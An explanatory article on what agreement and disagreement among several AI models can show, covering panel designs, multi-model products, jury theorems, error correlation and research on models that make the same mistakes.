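# Cross-checking AI models against one another: what their agreement and disagreement can tell a person who has to decide

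## What does it mean to check one AI model with another?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer trains the network on a huge body of writing, adjusting the weights until it predicts well which word, or piece of a word, comes next. Further training on graded answers and worked tasks teaches it to answer questions. ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google all run on such models. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. These steps repeat until the answer is complete. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers. Some answers contain fabrications, usually called hallucinations,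 which are specific details the model has invented, such as a name, a figure or a reference. They read as smoothly as the rest of the answer.

Many people who need to rely on an answer now ask more than one AI model. A cross-check means giving the same question or text to two or more separately trained models, called a panel, and comparing their responses. People tend to be reassured when the panel agrees and to treat disagreement as a warning. Either reaction can be reasonable or badly misleading, depending on the situation.

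### Several models once, or one model several times

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model again, which is called resampling. Researchers call it self-consistency when they take the most common of the repeated answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, explains that self-consistency rests on the assumption that an unsure model will vary its answers, and that an answer that recurs is therefore probably right.

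Suppose a model answers a sum eight times and gets it right three times. If the five wrong answers are all different, the right answer wins a vote three to one. If four of the five are the same wrong number, that number wins four to three. Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide using Qwen3, a family of Alibaba models whose step-by-step reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. In all ten comparisons, turning reasoning on raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. On 500 competition mathematics problems, that chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller of the two models. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so majority voting did not get worse overall. But the remaining errors were more likely to match, and the leading models of 2026 generally reason before they answer.

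*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small side experiment that points the same way. Three Claude models each answered 48 graduate-level science questions ten times. The most capable model was the most consistent, with an average self-agreement of 0.94 out of 1, but its majority answer was right only 58 per cent of the time, against 63 per cent for the middle model. That gap amounts to two or three questions and could easily be luck. The clearer result is that the most capable model gave nearly the same answer every time and was still wrong on about two questions in five.

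Developers of separately trained models make different choices about what text to train on and how to correct the result, so an oddity in one model's weights need not recur in another's. How much this helps depends on error correlation, the degree to which models are wrong on the same questions. A correlation of 0 means that one model's failure gives no hint of another's, and 1 means that they always fail together. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between different models of one family, and 0.47 between models of different families. Most of the drop comes from changing the model and little from changing the company, and even at 0.47 the errors are far from independent.

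The difference still matters in practice. With panel size and average accuracy held equal, Liu found that different models beat one resampled model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points on a thirty-problem mathematics competition, or about four or five problems. The models were older than the ones people consult in December 2026. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) treats resampling and consulting a second model as complementary, because repeated answers show how stable one model's output is, while a second model can show whether a differently trained network also gives that output a high probability.

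A person can easily resample the same company's models by accident. Microsoft's help pages list models from both OpenAI and Anthropic inside Copilot, its office assistant, so somebody who asks ChatGPT and then Copilot may be consulting OpenAI twice. A product with several models can also use only one of them on a given question. Axios' *One AI isn't enough anymore* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Copilot often route a question to whichever model seems to suit it. Routing a question this way doesn't check any model against another.

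### What the answers can differ on

In an invented example, a town is considering closing its high street to cars, and an official asks three separately trained models whether it should.

All three give the same traffic count, 9,000 vehicles a day. Model A treats the closure as a question of road safety and opens with collisions at the two crossings. Model B treats it as a question of shop revenue, and Model C as one of fairness to disabled residents, some of whom can reach the pharmacy only by car. Model B also mentions that the town tried a one-way scheme in 1987, but wrongly credits it to an engineer named Harold Pym. The engineer was Joan Ellery. The other two answers do not mention the scheme.

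The traffic count and the engineer's name are checkable claims, meaning that a source or a calculation can show whether they are right or wrong. The official can settle both by opening the traffic survey and the minutes from 1987. Matching answers are weaker evidence than the survey, since all three models may have learned the count from the same web page. The wrong name does not produce a disagreement, because only one model gave a name.

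Suppose the official also asks how much of the traffic would move to neighbouring streets, and the models give estimates of 40, 50 and 65 per cent. No document can show today which is closest, but a traffic count after the closure would. Until then, the official can average the estimates, look at how far apart they are, or ask what each one assumes about drivers who would give up the trip.

Road safety, shop revenue and fairness are framings. A framing is the choice of what the problem is, which considerations and options count, and what comes first. No survey could show that Model A's framing is correct and Model C's is false, and the official could accept all three at once. A framing can still be bad, for instance if it leaves out the people the decision hurts most. It also affects the rest of the answer, because someone who sees a road safety problem looks for collision figures and may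 never ask what happened to the shops' takings. The categories are less distinct in real answers (an estimate of lost revenue rests on both checkable figures and a view of whose revenue matters), but the official needs a different next step for each: look it up, weigh it, or decide what the town cares about.

### Four arrangements

The simplest cross-check is to compare the models' answers side by side. The official puts the question to each model in a separate conversation, so that no model receives another's answer, and then reads all three. The official combines the answers by noticing that the counts match, that the estimates vary, and that only Model C mentioned the pharmacy. This gets tiring with long reports, so many products add a synthesiser, a model that merges the panel's answers into one text. The synthesiser then determines what appears as agreement and how much space each point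 gets. An official who reads only the merged text has left the combining to the synthesiser, even if the separate answers are easily available.

In a vote, a counting rule combines the models' answers. In Liu's version, each model solves the problem once without seeing the others' work, a program groups equivalent answers, and the largest group wins. The winning group's share of the panel, say three models out of four, also serves as a measure of confidence. Liu compares the models to jurors and contrasts them with panels of judges, which score answers that another model has written. Counting requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For computer code, Liu counted two programs as agreeing when they produced identical outputs on the same inputs. The town could count the answers as votes for "close it" or "leave it open", but the tally would discard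 the three framings, which hold most of the answers' value.

When one model acts as a critic, another writes a draft, and the critic receives the question and the draft and looks for faults. One of the models, or a synthesiser, then writes the corrected version. *EdgeJury* (2026) recommends using a second model because a model revising its own work may miss its own errors. Liu has evidence for this: when one model scored its own twelve solutions to each of 674 olympiad problems, the solution it rated highest was right 62.2 per cent of the time, compared with 65.4 per cent for its most common answer. A model usually combines the draft and the criticism, so the reader gets a single finished text, often with no record of the critic's objections. The critic also starts from another model's draft and may not question its focus. If Model B's answer on the high street is about shops, Model A may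 well correct the engineer's name but leave the answer about shops.

Debate goes back to 2023 work by Du and colleagues, which *From Talking Words to Sharing Thoughts* (2026) describes as several model instances proposing and debating answers over multiple rounds. Each model first answers alone, then receives the others' answers, replies to them and revises its own. This repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers match. A vote, a synthesiser or the person reading the final round then combines the answers. The models in Du's method could be copies of one model, in which case the debate is closer to resampling than to a cross-check. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) notes that debate takes a lot of computation and, worse, that the models can give in to one another and settle on a wrong answer. Agreement at the end of a debate is therefore weaker evidence than the same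 agreement at the start, before any model has received the others' answers, so the first-round answers are worth keeping.

### The products

Working systems tend to mix these arrangements. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published LLM Council, a program he had written over a weekend to help him read books with several models. According to his description, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025), the program sends a question to several models, asks them to "review and rank each other's work", and has a "Chairman LLM" produce the final response. VentureBeat adds that the models see one another's answers anonymously. The chairman acts as a synthesiser, and the panel members act as critics when they rank the answers. Karpathy noticed that the panel kept ranking OpenAI's GPT-5.1 first, while he found it too wordy and preferred Google's Gemini. This is one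 reader's taste in notes on book chapters, but it is an early case of a panel agreeing on a preference that its user did not share.

Perplexity, a company that sells an AI search engine, launched Model Council on 5 February 2026. The user picks three models, each answers independently, and a synthesiser sets out where they agree, where they differ and what only one of them contributed. Users can still read the full answers, according to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*. Perplexity's announcement, quoted in LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council* (2026), promised a "more accurate, higher-confidence answer". According to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs*, the company reasons that any single model has blind spots, that agreement is a reason to act faster, and that disagreement is a reason to check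 further. LeBigData objected that matching answers can look more reliable than they are. At launch the feature came only with Perplexity's most expensive plans, at $200 a month for an individual.

Microsoft followed on 30 March 2026 with two features for Researcher, the part of Copilot that writes long reports from web pages and a company's own files. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post by a Microsoft employee, describes both. In Critique, one model plans the work, gathers sources and writes a draft, and a second checks whether the draft is complete, its sources are reliable and evidence backs each key claim. According to Microsoft's help page, OpenAI's GPT writes the draft and Anthropic's Claude reviews it. Microsoft claims that this pairing scores higher on a benchmark of research tasks than one model alone. gauravanand wrote that the reviewer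 should not become "a second author", but in the same post the reviewer produces the improved report, so in practice it does the combining as well as the critiquing.

Council, the other feature, has a GPT model and a Claude model each write a complete report on the same question. A third "judge" model then writes a cover letter explaining where the two reports agree and diverge, including differences "in magnitude, framing, or interpretation". When the two models disagree, there is no majority, so the reader has to settle the disagreement. Axios reported that Council costs about 2.5 times as much as a single model, while Critique adds about 20 per cent to the cost.

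At launch, Critique was to run by default under Researcher's automatic setting, but by 29 April Microsoft's *MC1265765* (2026), a notice to administrators, described it as running when the user selects it. Critique and Council both started in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. In April, Microsoft's *RM553213* (2026), the roadmap entry for Council, listed general release for July 2026. In August, Microsoft's *RM558538* (2026), the entry for Critique, still listed it as in development, with general release planned for December.

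New products like this keep appearing. *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* (Foroudian, 26 November 2026) describes a phone app that combines answers from OpenAI, Gemini and Claude. According to this promotional description, the app accepts only information that the models' consensus supports. Applied literally to the high street example, that rule would remove the wrong engineer, but also the residents who cannot reach the pharmacy without a car, whom only Model C mentioned.

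## Why should several judges do better than one, and when do they not?

The mathematical case for asking several judges goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a theorem about juries. It covers groups that decide by majority vote between two possible answers, one of them right. The arithmetic is the same whether the voters are jurors, doctors or AI models, so "judge" here means anyone or anything that gives an answer.

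If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, all three are right 51.2 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Exactly two are right 38.4 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, in three possible arrangements). The majority is right in both cases, so it is right 89.6 per cent of the time. With five such judges the figure is 94.2 per cent, with nine it is 98.0, and it approaches 100 as the panel grows.

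The improvement comes entirely from the votes in which all three agree. A unanimous answer from these judges is right 98.5 per cent of the time. A two-to-one answer is right exactly 80 per cent of the time, no better than asking one judge, because the dissenting vote cancels out one of the majority's votes. A majority's reliability depends on its margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of fourteen independent judges who are each 70 per cent accurate. Their majority is right 93.8 per cent of the time overall, but only 84.5 per cent of the time when the vote is eight to six.

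Some dissent is normal even in an excellent panel. If twenty independent judges are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two judges will be in the minority on 61 per cent of questions.

### Competence

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's original conditions: the judges are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, no shared influence affects their votes, and each picks one of exactly two options. The theorem still holds under some looser versions of these conditions, but it can fail if the judges are not competent or not independent.

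If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 per cent of the time and a majority of nine 26.7 per cent. A person could consult such a panel without knowing it, because a model that is right on 80 per cent of questions overall can still be wrong more often than not on one kind of question, perhaps because a popular misconception is common in its training data. Sasahara and colleagues point out that the votes can't reveal this, since judges who are right 30 per cent of the time split exactly as often, and by the same margins, as judges who are right 70 per cent of the time.

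When there are more than two possible answers, a group can reach the right one even if each judge is right less than half the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, List and Goodin showed in 2001 that the most popular answer in a large group of independent judges will almost certainly be right as long as each judge is more likely to choose the right answer than any particular wrong one. Judges who are right only 40 per cent of the time can therefore still reach the right answer as a group if their mistakes are split evenly among three wrong answers, at 20 per cent each. But if 45 per cent of them make the same mistake, the most popular answer will be wrong.

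### Independence

Judges who never communicate can still fail the independence condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anything that influences two judges at once, such as a misleading witness or a shared way of reasoning, makes them more likely to be wrong together. The three high street models are therefore not independent if they all learned the traffic count from the same web page, even if each was asked in a separate conversation.

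Suppose that on nine questions in ten each model is right seven times in eight, and that the tenth is a trap on which each is right only one time in eight. Each model is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, but the majority of three is now right 86.6 per cent of the time instead of 89.6. Adding models cannot raise that above 90 per cent, because a big panel gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the traps wrong. This illustrates a newer jury theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers to Condorcet's. Under it, larger groups still do better, but even a very large group remains fallible because it is limited by the evidence its members share.

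Real questions don't divide neatly into ordinary ones and traps. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses a smoother version, in which each model's verdict depends on a random component common to all the models and another of its own. Adding models averages out the individual components but not the common one. If each model has accuracy p and the common component accounts for a share ρ of the variation, the majority vote of infinitely many models is still wrong with probability Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 80 per cent accuracy and ρ = 0.5, that probability is 11.7 per cent, so more than half of a single model's 20 per cent error rate remains however many models vote. At the values of ρ that Li and Hai measured between openly available models from different families, 21 to 90 per cent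 of a single model's error rate would remain.

Extra judges can also do harm. In a 1989 model by Boland and colleagues, one judge is an opinion leader whom each of the others copies with some probability. If everyone is 80 per cent accurate and the others copy the leader half the time, a panel of three is right 82.4 per cent of the time and a panel of seven about 83.5 per cent. Beyond seven, the figure falls back towards 80 because the majority in a large panel is wrong nearly every time the leader is. If the others copied less than 37.5 per cent of the time, the majority would approach certainty of being right as the panel grew, as Condorcet found. Some dependence is therefore tolerable, but people consulting AI models rarely know how much there is.

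### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

For estimates, such as the share of traffic that would move to neighbouring streets, the harm from dependence between judges is easy to express. Suppose n judges each make an estimate and the official averages them. Each judge's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely the errors scatter, and any two judges' errors have correlation r.

The variance of the average is the sum over all n² pairings of the judges' errors, divided by n². Pairing each judge with itself gives n terms of σ². Pairing different judges gives n(n − 1) terms of rσ². Together:

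variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m fully independent judges the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Error correlation r | Three judges are worth | Nine judges are worth | No panel is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

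The last column is 1/r, which the formula approaches as n grows. At a correlation of 0.5, consulting any number of models gives a person the equivalent of less than two independent opinions. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

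Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that number to at most about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) uses the same formula and estimates that a panel of 21 AI judge configurations is equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

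The effective number is exact for averages of equally accurate, equally correlated estimates, but even there it covers only scatter. If all the models underestimate the displaced traffic by ten points, the average will too. For votes, the effective number is only a rough guide, because the correlation between pairs of judges does not determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of every pair. If the third is always wrong when the other two are, the majority is wrong 12 per cent of the time. But the same correlations also fit a panel in which no judge is ever wrong alone, exactly two are wrong on 24 per cent of questions, and all three are wrong on another 4 per cent. That majority is wrong 28 per cent of the time, so it would be better to ask any one of the judges.

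### What the spread of the answers reveals

The three high street estimates of displaced traffic, 40, 50 and 65 per cent, average 51.7. Suppose a count after the closure shows the true figure was 55. The models were off by 15, 5 and 10 points, so their average squared error is about 117. The average estimate was off by 3.3 points, a squared error of about 11. The difference, about 106, equals the spread of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from their own average.

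This always holds. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks, though it applies to any set of estimates:

squared error of the average = average squared error − spread

It follows from writing each judge's error as the error of the average plus the judge's distance from the average. Squaring this produces a cross term, which disappears when summed over all the judges because their distances from the average add up to zero.

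Unless all the estimates are identical, their average has a smaller squared error than the judges have on average. This is true whether or not the judges are independent. But the average can still do worse than the best judge. If the true figure had been 75, the average would have missed by 23 points and the model that answered 65 by only 10.

Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that "We want the networks to disagree!", on the condition that the extra disagreement does not make the individual networks less accurate. People who praise diversity often drop the condition. With a true figure of 55, replace the estimate of 65 by a wild 95. The spread jumps from 106 to 572, but the average squared error jumps further, to 617, and the squared error of the average goes up from 11 to 44. Diversity helps when the judges are about as good as before and miss in different directions. (The Hong–Page theorem,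 another common argument for diversity, concerns groups that search for solutions and has different conditions.)

A person can work out the spread before knowing the truth. Since a squared error cannot be negative, the judges' average squared error is at least as large as the spread. For estimates of 40, 50 and 65, the square root of the average squared error must therefore be about 10 points or more, wherever the truth lies. The spread sets no maximum, so three estimates of 50 have a spread of zero but could all be 30 points off. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five small networks on a simple curve and chose each new training example where the networks disagreed most. The networks learned the curve better than they did from randomly chosen examples.

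### What agreement is worth

For questions with a single right answer, such as who engineered the 1987 one-way scheme, a person usually wants to know how often two models are wrong when they agree. The person can calculate this from how often each model is wrong, how often both are wrong on the same question, and how often they then give the same wrong answer.

Suppose each of two models is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1 per cent of questions. Now suppose instead that both are wrong on 5 per cent, an error correlation of 0.44. For 1,000 questions the results are:

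| | Independent errors | Both wrong on 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, and both are right | 810 | 850 |
| Agree on the same wrong answer | 6 | 30 |
| Disagree, and one is right | 180 | 100 |
| Disagree, and both are wrong | 4 | 20 |

With independent errors, the models agree on 816 questions, and 6 of those answers (0.7 per cent) are wrong. With correlated errors, they agree on 880 questions, and 30 of those answers (3.4 per cent) are wrong. The error rate among agreed answers is nearly five times as high, but the person comparing the answers sees only that the models agree a little more often.

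Agreement still has value here, because an answer that both models give is wrong 3.4 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for an answer from one model. But someone who checks only disagreements will miss 30 of the 100 errors each model makes in the 1,000 questions, compared with 6 if the errors were independent. Those 30 will also seem more reliable because a second model gave the same answer. Perplexity's reasoning that agreement justifies acting faster may therefore be sound for a restaurant booking but unsound for a drug dose, even when the error rates are the same.

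The result also depends on the question. If there are only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong must agree, and the share of wrong answers among agreed ones rises from 3.4 to 5.6 per cent. Difficulty matters more than the number of possible answers. Suppose each model is wrong on 40 per cent of hard questions and both are wrong on 25 per cent, again with the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases. A quarter of the agreed answers are then wrong, although the error correlation is slightly lower than before, at 0.38. People tend to seek a second opinion on hard questions, so an average over all questions probably overstates what agreement is worth to them.

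Kohli found the effect in a larger panel of nine models, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9 per cent of those. Independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99 per cent of their unanimous answers. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent, and on 29 of the 51 they all chose the same wrong label. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items that divided them, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. But a gap this large is hard to explain by ambiguity alone.

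### Programs that failed together

Engineers had tested the independence assumption on software decades earlier. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority output. In the 1980s, the Airbus A310 used a two-program variant to control its wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected itself if the two outputs differed by too much. The reliability calculations assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

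Knight and Leveson tested that in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, for a simple anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Once each program had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs.

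Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) later calculated that if the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

The students had made mistakes on the same parts of the problem. They had not copied one another, since the faults common to several programs appeared at both universities. One condition required the program to detect whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees when the points are in line, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with the others.

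Knight and Leveson had tested only one application, and they wrote that multi-version systems might still work, though less reliably than the independence calculation predicts. Some advocates of the method attacked the study anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they complained of inaccurate statements about their work and stressed that they had examined only one hypothesis, that failures are statistically independent.

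Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which are models that write and test software with little supervision (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the trial cases. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 115 such inputs. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle passing through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

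Voting still helped. Single programs failed on 387 inputs on average, and majority votes among three programs failed on 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the method, but the averages exaggerate the benefit because one program failed on 10,469 inputs. The other 47 averaged about 173. Voting easily corrects for a program like that, but it does much less about a mistake that two of the three programs share. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs, which is 25 times fewer than the worst single program but nearly as many as a typical faulty program.

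### Questions without a right answer

All of these calculations need a right answer. Condorcet's 80 per cent is a rate of correct judgments, the Krogh–Vedelsby identity measures distance from a true value, and Knight and Leveson could count failures because they had a trusted reference program. Dietrich and Spiekermann's handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* describes the existence of an objectively correct option as the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. Sasahara and colleagues give the example that whether two drugs interact has a true answer, while whether a policy is fair is typically a question of values.

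The line can be disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a jury theorem could apply to a moral question if there were a moral fact for the vote to track, which could even be a social convention that existed before the vote. It suggests that in politics the usual obstacle to applying the theorem is that the question is ambiguous. Some voters choosing a president may be judging who would best serve the public good, and others who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, so a vote on one question is not a wrong answer to the other.

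Framings have the same problem. Suppose two of the three models had treated closing the high street as a matter of road safety, and only Model C as one of fairness to disabled residents. The official would need to know how often each model picks the right framing to turn that two-to-one vote into a probability that road safety is the right one, and nobody has a list of right framings to score the models against. The vote shows only which framing is more common among these three models.

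## How often do different models make the same mistake?

The value of two models' agreement depends partly on how often their wrong answers match. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for several hundred models, using two leaderboards (public rankings) that record each model's answer to every test question.

When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. If they had picked at random among the wrong options, they would have matched 13 per cent of the time. The leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Every pair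 of models on Hugging Face matched more often than chance would predict, as did 97.5 per cent of the pairs on Helm.

Some pairs behaved almost like a single model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so comparing their answers would have exposed almost none of those errors. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models.

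Some shared errors come from the test rather than the models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that, on a similar test, every pair of 37 models gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer, but in six of those seven the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was right. Such near-unanimity was rare, even among the 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, so bad keys probably explain only a small part of the matching. Still, when a whole panel contradicts a reference work in the same way, the reference work is worth checking too.

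### Why better models share more errors

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were accurate models overall. On Helm, a typical pair from different companies gave the same answer to 60 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The regression by Kim and colleagues implies 74 per cent for a pair in which each model was one standard deviation more accurate than average. Sharing a company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company added 7 and a shared architecture added 8.

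A likely reason is that weak models guess. If a question has one right option, one near miss and two absurd ones, models that don't understand it will choose more or less at random, so when two of them are wrong, their answers will match about a third of the time. Better models will rule out the absurd options, so when two of them are wrong, both will have chosen the near miss. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to correct, and that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

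*ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning by analogy in several languages, provides some evidence for this. In Arabic, 34 per cent of the models' errors fell on near-matches and 27 per cent on randomly chosen wrong options. In Amharic, where the models did little better than guessing, the errors were spread almost evenly.

If this explanation is right, models' errors match partly because better models have stopped making silly mistakes. The mistakes that remain are plausible ones, which a second good model is more likely to repeat, so a person cross-checking an answer is less likely to catch them.

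Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a different measure. They compare how often two models agree on all questions, including those they get right, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions and their answers are independent, both will be right on 64 per cent and they will give the same wrong answer on another 1.3 per cent. Their expected agreement is therefore 65.3 per cent. If they agree on 85 per cent, their similarity is 0.57, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full version of this measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option, so a model split 51 to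 49 doesn't count as the opposite of one split 49 to 51.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Their data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so this is weaker confirmation than new data would provide. Their baseline also assumes that a model's correct answers are spread randomly across questions, so two models that both answer the easy questions correctly will count as somewhat similar. However, similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main reason for the trend.

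### When one model grades or ranks for another

Shared errors distort the results when one model marks another's work. Without an answer key, the judging model can only compare the work with its own answer. If that answer is wrong, the judging model gives credit for the same mistake and rejects the right answer.

For example, suppose the judge is right on 80 questions out of 100 and gives a mark for each answer that matches its own. A weaker model is right on 60, including five that the judge gets wrong. Both are therefore wrong on 15 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on nine of them, the judge awards 55 + 9 = 64 marks. A stronger model is right on 90, including 13 that the judge gets wrong. Both are wrong on seven questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on four, the judge awards 77 + 4 = 81 marks. The weaker model's score is four marks too high and the stronger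 model's is nine too low, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 marks to 17.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern with every judge they tried on Helm, and some judges gave especially generous marks to models from their own company. When Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models, the judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's larger Qwen models marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of those from Meta's much larger Llama 3.1, although Llama was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Picking a judge from another company is therefore not enough to make the marking neutral.

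In their third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor fits for the job, so the rejections weren't necessarily all mistakes. But when one firm's model underrates an applicant, the next firm's model may make the same mistake.

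### Forecasts and the outcome they share

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models by now, for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The three pairs of models had error correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Leaving out the questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data raised the average to 0.78. Spiro concluded that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

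The measure doesn't support that conclusion, because both errors are calculated from the same outcome. Two forecasters who always say 50 per cent both have an error of −0.5 when an event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't. Their errors correlate perfectly, even though their forecasts don't distinguish one event from another.

Even forecasters who picked numbers at random would have more highly correlated errors than Spiro's models. If their numbers are unrelated to the events and to each other, the error correlation is V / (V + S), where V is the variance of the outcomes and S is the variance of each forecaster's numbers. If half of the events happen, V is 0.25. If each forecaster's numbers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, S is 0.04 and the correlation is 0.86.

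The same problem arises in a more realistic case. Suppose half the events happen, and forecasters give an average of 64 per cent to events that happen and 36 per cent to events that don't, with a separate random scatter of 19 points for each forecaster. Their error correlation is 0.78. Their average squared error is 0.166, within the range of 0.161 to 0.183 that Spiro found for the three models. Yet these imaginary forecasters share nothing except the outcome. Averaging the forecasts of a large group would give close to 64 per cent for every event that happened and 36 per cent for every event that didn't, so anyone who knew this could tell the two apart almost perfectly.

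A correlation of 0.77 implies that simple averaging would reduce the squared error only a little, but it can't show that the models reason alike. Correlating the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would be a better test of that. All three models in Spiro's data overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a shared fault.

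Spiro also compares the models and people on different questions. The models' error correlation of 0.77 comes from these 568 questions, while the range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters comes from a 2014 publication by Mannes and colleagues. People forecasting the same events as the models would have shared the outcomes too, so their errors might also have been highly correlated. Forecasting methods built by people can make correlated errors. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) examined disease-forecasting models from different research teams and found clusters within which errors often correlated above 0.95, with much weaker or even negative correlations between clusters.

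The résumé ratings have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found error correlations of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies, but they calculated each error by subtracting their own rating of the résumé from the model's. Any oddity in their rating therefore appears in both models' measured errors.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (November 2026) deals with this better. Fifteen small models made rough numerical estimates, much like those of displaced traffic in the high street example. Errors in single estimates correlated at 0.59 between different models and at 0.91 between two estimates from the same model. The models' average errors on each question correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, even after a correction for the tendency of errors to vary with the size of the true answer. So these models tended to err in the same direction on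 the same questions. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike in this than others.

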